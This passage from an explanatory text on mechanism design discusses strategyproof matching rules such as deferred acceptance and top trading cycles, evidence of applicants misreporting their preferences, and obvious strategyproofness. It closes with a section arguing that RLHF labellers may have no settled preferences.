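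With more dimensions, even zero regret does not ensure Pareto efficiency, as the feature-wise median showed. A guarantee about the objective, the total expected distance, is more useful. If a rule's approximation ratio is 1.107, no other outcome can shorten every party's expected distance by 10%, because that would also cut the total by 10%, and the ratio would be at least 1.111.

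## School and hospital matching

School districts and medical associations use strategyproof rules on a large scale, so their records are the best evidence of how such rules work in practice. New York City adopted one in 2003 to assign over 90,000 students a year to high schools. The American match for newly qualified doctors offered 37,425 first-year hospital positions in 2023, according to *Natural interviewing equilibria in matching settings*.

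In most of the earlier cases, one outcome applied to all parties. Here each student gets their own place and cares only about that place. The definition of strategyproofness stays the same, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, because it assumes that parties may rank all outcomes strictly. For example, there are six ways to match three students with three single-seat schools. A given student goes to a given school in two of them and is indifferent between those two.

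Weak Pareto is also very easy to satisfy here. A match satisfies it if at least one student gets their first choice, because no other match could be strictly better for that student. Strong Pareto is therefore the main test of whether a match wastes opportunities.

### Deferred acceptance

The usual rule is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each student applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and each school compares its new applicants with those it is holding. The process ends when no school rejects anyone.

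The following example comes from Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*. Each school has one seat.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1's ranking | $s_2$ | $s_1$ | $s_3$ |
| Student 2's ranking | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
| Student 3's ranking | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
| Priority at $s_1$ | Student 1 | Student 3 | Student 2 |
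| Priority at $s_2$ | Student 2 | Student 1 | Student 3 |

Student 1 applies to $s_2$ and the others apply to $s_1$, which keeps student 3 and rejects student 2. Student 2 then applies to $s_2$ and displaces student 1, who applies to $s_1$ and displaces student 3. Student 3 applies to $s_2$, which rejects the application, and then goes to $s_3$. The result is student 1 at $s_1$, student 2 at $s_2$ and student 3 at $s_3$.

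No student can gain by lying. Student 1 could get only $s_1$ or $s_3$ by changing their own report, student 2 only $s_2$ or $s_3$, and student 3 only $s_3$. Each already has the best school they could get. In general, a student who asks for a better school first keeps their priority at the next one, because schools accept students only provisionally.

But students 1 and 2 each have their second choice and would each get their first by swapping. Student 3 would stay at $s_3$. The match therefore violates strong Pareto. It satisfies weak Pareto, because somebody has to take $s_3$, which all three rank last.

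Deferred acceptance satisfies weak Pareto more generally, meaning that no other matching makes every student better off. Suppose every student ends up with a place. To do better, each would need a seat at a school that had rejected them. Schools that have rejected someone are full, and the last student to apply isn't at any of them, because the last application goes to a school with a free seat, which has never rejected anyone. The schools that rejected students therefore have fewer seats than there are students, so they can't take everyone.

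The inefficiency in the example comes from student 3's application to $s_1$, which sets off a chain of rejections that ends with student 3 losing that seat. If student 3 had left $s_1$ off their list, the other two students would have got their first choices and student 3 would still have gone to $s_3$. So a group can coordinate its reports to make some members better off and none worse off.

The rule doesn't make the swap because it protects priorities. A match is stable if no student prefers another school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority. After the swap, student 2 would be at $s_1$, where student 3 has higher priority. In New York, many schools rank applicants themselves, so an unstable match would give a school and a student reason to make a private arrangement. Under the old system, some schools hid seats to fill them later with students they preferred.

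### Why no strategyproof rule does better for everyone

Suppose a designer changes deferred acceptance so that it makes the swap and leaves no student worse off at any profile. Now let student 1's true ranking be $s_2, s_3, s_1$. Deferred acceptance assigns student 1 to $s_3$, student 2 to $s_2$ and student 3 to $s_1$, which is student 3's first choice. Student 2 could improve only by taking student 3's seat, and student 1 only by taking student 2's, so the new rule must keep this match. But student 1 can then get $s_2$ instead of $s_3$ by reporting $s_2, s_1, s_3$, which triggers the swap.

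Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule improves on deferred acceptance, whether or not the rule respects priorities. Suppose a strategyproof rule never leaves anyone worse off than deferred acceptance does, and at some profile it gives one student a better school, $t$. Now suppose that student lists $t$ as the only acceptable school. Deferred acceptance must leave the student without a place, since otherwise the student could have obtained $t$ under deferred acceptance by lying.

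The new rule must also leave them without a place, because any match that improves on deferred acceptance places exactly the same students. Such a match can't drop anyone, and to place someone extra it would have to fill a seat that deferred acceptance left empty even though a student wanted it, which stability rules out. But a student who truly wants only $t$ could get it from the new rule by submitting the original, longer list, so the new rule is not strategyproof.

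So, like the feature-wise median, deferred acceptance can leave gains unused although no strategyproof rule dominates it.

### What the students of New York could have gained

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues measured those gains using the lists that about 79,000 eighth-graders submitted in 2006–2007. Many schools give large groups of applicants the same priority, and a lottery breaks the ties. The researchers ran deferred acceptance with 250 lotteries. For each result, they first looked for swaps that respected the schools' own priorities, though not the lottery, and then for swaps that ignored priorities altogether. The table gives averages.

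| | Deferred acceptance | After swaps that respect priorities | After all swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with their first choice | 32,105 | 32,702 | 34,708 |
| Students without a place | 5,613 | 5,613 | 5,613 |
| Students who gain at this step | – | 1,488 | 4,297 |

Keeping the rule strategyproof means forgoing the first round of swaps, which would help 1.9% of students. The second round would help another 5.5%, but about 34,900 students, or eight for each student this round helps, would then prefer a school that had admitted someone with lower priority.

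In the same exercise for about 2,900 elementary school applicants in Boston, fewer than seven could gain from both rounds together. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the pattern of preferences, since the cities differ in geography and transport and the Boston children were younger. They do not identify which patterns cause large losses.

These gains are potential, because they assume that students would submit the same lists under a rule that rewards lying. The New York lists aren't fully protected from strategic ranking, because students could rank at most 12 schools, and 20% to 28% of applicants ranked 12.

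The design of the lottery mattered more than the first round of swaps. City officials thought a separate lottery for each school would be fairer. In the simulations, separate lotteries gave 2,255 fewer students their first choice than a single lottery did, but also left 187 fewer without a place. The three-student example shows how separate lotteries cause inefficiency. If the schools had no priorities of their own, only separate lotteries could produce the order 1, 3, 2 at one school and 2, 1, 3 at another. A single lottery would give every school the same order, and deferred acceptance would become a serial dictatorship, which is Pareto efficient.

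### Top trading cycles

A designer who gives up stability can have both strategyproofness and Pareto efficiency by using top trading cycles. *TTC Domains* (Goel and Tamura, 2026) studies this rule in a setting where each person starts with one object. Each person points to the owner of their favourite object. At least one cycle must form, and everyone in a cycle gets their favourite object and leaves. The rest repeat the procedure with the remaining objects.

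To apply this to the three students, we treat the student with top priority at a school as the owner of its seat. Student 1 owns $s_1$ and student 2 owns $s_2$, but each wants the other's seat, so they trade. Student 3 gets $s_3$.

| Student 1's ranking | Deferred acceptance gives students 1, 2, 3 | Top trading cycles gives students 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $s_2, s_1, s_3$ | $s_1, s_2, s_3$ | $s_2, s_1, s_3$ |
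| $s_2, s_3, s_1$ | $s_3, s_2, s_1$ | $s_2, s_1, s_3$ |

Top trading cycles doesn't contradict the theorem about improvements, because it isn't better for everyone at every profile. In the second row, student 3 gets their last choice instead of their first. Student 3's priority over student 2 at $s_1$ has no effect once student 1 has traded the seat away.

Top trading cycles also prevents any group from misreporting in a way that helps some members and hurts none. When people may hold any strict ranking, it is the only strategyproof and Pareto efficient rule that never gives anyone an object they like less than their own. Goel and Tamura credit this result to Ma in 1994. Without the efficiency condition, letting everyone keep their own object would also qualify. That rule ignores reports, as a constant rule does, and it gives the same match as deferred acceptance in the first row of the table.

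Goel and Tamura show exactly which narrower domains Ma's result holds on. For every set of objects, if two objects can each be ranked first within the set, the domain must also allow them to be ranked first and second, in either order. The proof that ontoness implies weak Pareto needed a similar ranking. Single-peaked preferences fail this condition, so Ma's result does not hold for them and other rules become possible.

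### Applicants who turn down free money

All these results assume that people tell the truth when it is in their interest. This is hard to check because researchers usually see only what people report. The Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology is a rare exception. Some programmes offered the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants ranked the two versions separately. The scholarships were prestigious, unconditional and worth from about $2,000 to $23,000 a year at master's level, so almost anyone who wanted the place should have ranked the funded version higher.

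Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, the economists who designed this match, studied its first two years, 2014 and 2015, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, a working paper later published as *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021). Of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place also offered with funding, 137 (19.5%) either ranked the unfunded version higher or left out the funded one. The match used a version of deferred acceptance, and every email to applicants had stated that lying could only hurt them.

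Of 130 applicants who misreported in this way, only 3 to 10 lost a scholarship as a result. Applicants whom no programme was willing to admit were about twice as likely to misreport, and they had nothing to lose. The method detects only one kind of lie, and would miss someone who ranked a less competitive programme above their real favourite.

Hassidim and colleagues consider several explanations:

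- Applicants may have made technical mistakes. But the system displayed a warning when someone ranked only one version of a place, and fewer than 4% of the misreporters they surveyed mentioned a technical problem.
- Long lists may be tiresome to fill in. That could explain leaving out the funded version, but 73 lists included both versions in the wrong order.
- Some people may dislike scholarships. Yet of 289 applicants' lists with several such programmes, 24 ranked the funded version higher for one programme and not for another.
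- Applicants may have thought that asking for less would improve their chances, or that they had no hope of a scholarship. These were the reasons they gave most often, and Hassidim and colleagues find them the most plausible.

People may also avoid asking for things they expect to be refused, to spare themselves disappointment. Hassidim and colleagues doubt this explanation, though a model with such loss aversion fits laboratory data on serial dictatorship better than one without it. If the explanation is right, some of these applicants made no mistake, because they cared about how rejection would feel, and strategyproofness is defined only in terms of the place they get.

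### Surveys and laboratory evidence

Surveys of medical students give similar evidence. Hassidim and colleagues cite a survey by the economist Alex Rees-Jones in which 17% of 579 American medical students said the list they had submitted to the hospital match did not show their true order of preference. Only 5% gave a strategic reason. Others mentioned family or location, which may have been part of what they wanted. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues asked students at one medical school about lists they had not yet submitted in *Misunderstanding the Match* (2020), and 88 of 140 said their perceived competitiveness would influence their ranking at least moderately.

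Surveys may understate the problem. In Israel, only 29 of the 53 respondents who had misreported their preference for funding admitted it.

Laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the researcher sets the rewards. Hassidim and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Sönmez in which about 30% of participants misreported under deferred acceptance and more did so under top trading cycles. They also reanalysed data from the economist Shengwu Li. Groups of four people ranked four cash prizes, and a serial dictatorship allocated the prizes in order of a random priority score. Everyone should have listed the prizes from largest to smallest, but 29% of lists were out of order. The average misreport cost $0.21, in a game that paid about $0.64 a round.

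Each person knew their score before ranking the prizes. Those with the lowest score misreported about 37 percentage points more often than those with the highest. Since the scores were random, the difference was caused by expecting to do badly, not by ability. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, 2017) reviewed evidence from several countries and found that misreporting was more common among people who expected strong competition and among those with lower cognitive ability.

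This weakens the argument that strategyproof rules in schools protect families who lack the time or knowledge to strategize. Weaker applicants may still harm themselves under such a rule, although they no longer need to predict what others will do.

### Making honesty obvious

Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, for rules under which people can see that honesty is their best strategy without working through every case. It requires that, at the first point where a lie would differ from the truth, the best possible result of lying is no better than the worst possible result of telling the truth.

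Suppose the prizes are worth $1.00, $0.75, $0.50 and $0.25. If people submit lists, an honest person might get only $0.25, while someone who lists $0.75 first might get $0.75. Lying never helps in any particular case, but comparing the best result from lying with the worst result from honesty can make lying look tempting. If people instead take turns in order of priority and choose from the prizes that are left, choosing the largest guarantees that prize, and any other choice gives less. Both procedures have the same outcome if everyone is honest, but only taking turns is obviously strategyproof.

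Auctions show the same contrast. In a sealed-bid auction for one item under the VCG rule, an honest bidder may win nothing, while an exaggerated bid might win at a low price. In an auction where the price rises in steps, a bidder only has to stay in until the price reaches their value, because staying longer cannot bring a profit and leaving earlier gives up a chance of one.

Deferred acceptance can't always be converted in this way. Hassidim and colleagues credit Ashlagi and Gonczarowski with proving that, in general, no procedure with the same outcomes is obviously strategyproof for applicants. In the three-school example, student 3 may get $s_3$ by ranking honestly, but might get $s_2$ by ranking it first if the others wanted different schools.

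A school district that can't change its matching procedure can still describe it differently. It could tell students that other students' reports determine which schools are open to them, and that the rule then assigns them the open school they ranked highest. This menu description makes it clear that a false list can only lead to a worse choice from the same menu. The tool that showed LLM agents the payoff of every report served a similar purpose.

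Telling people to be honest has had limited success. According to a report that Hassidim and colleagues quote, parents in Denver and New Orleans had heard the official advice to list schools in their true order of preference, but few trusted it. The report suggested letting parents try mock lotteries.

*Not quite the best response* describes an experiment in which people made one decision without strategic uncertainty and another after learning something about how others were playing. Learning about other people's mistakes made them less truthful, although their best choice hadn't changed. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, a research blog post, reports that people in a school-choice experiment still misreported based on their beliefs, even when the best strategy was supposedly obvious. Telling participants about school capacities as well as priorities reduced the number of students with a justified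 complaint, but not to zero.

### When there is no settled preference to report

The Israeli applicants presumably knew that they would rather have the scholarship, but labellers who rate a chatbot's answers may have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels express no opinion, and that people make up others on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

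They looked for labellers who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In the PRISM dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one labeller gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of labellers' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

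It is harder to say how often people have no preference at all. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM as showing no preference, but they had selected those 44 because they were inconsistent, and the classification depends on judgement. Careless labelling could also explain some cases, though Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and type of content.

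The inconsistencies also don't cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labellers rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Whether removing them produces better reward models is still unknown.

A rule is strategyproof if no party can increase its true reward by lying, which presupposes that each party has a true reward. No incentive, such as a charge for influence, can create one, and neither can a clearer description of the rule. Pareto efficiency also presupposes that people have preferences. Developers would have to change what they ask, for example by repeating some questions to test for consistency, clarifying what "helpful" means, or letting labellers say that they have no opinion. In ordinary surveys, offering that last option greatly changes the distribution of answers.
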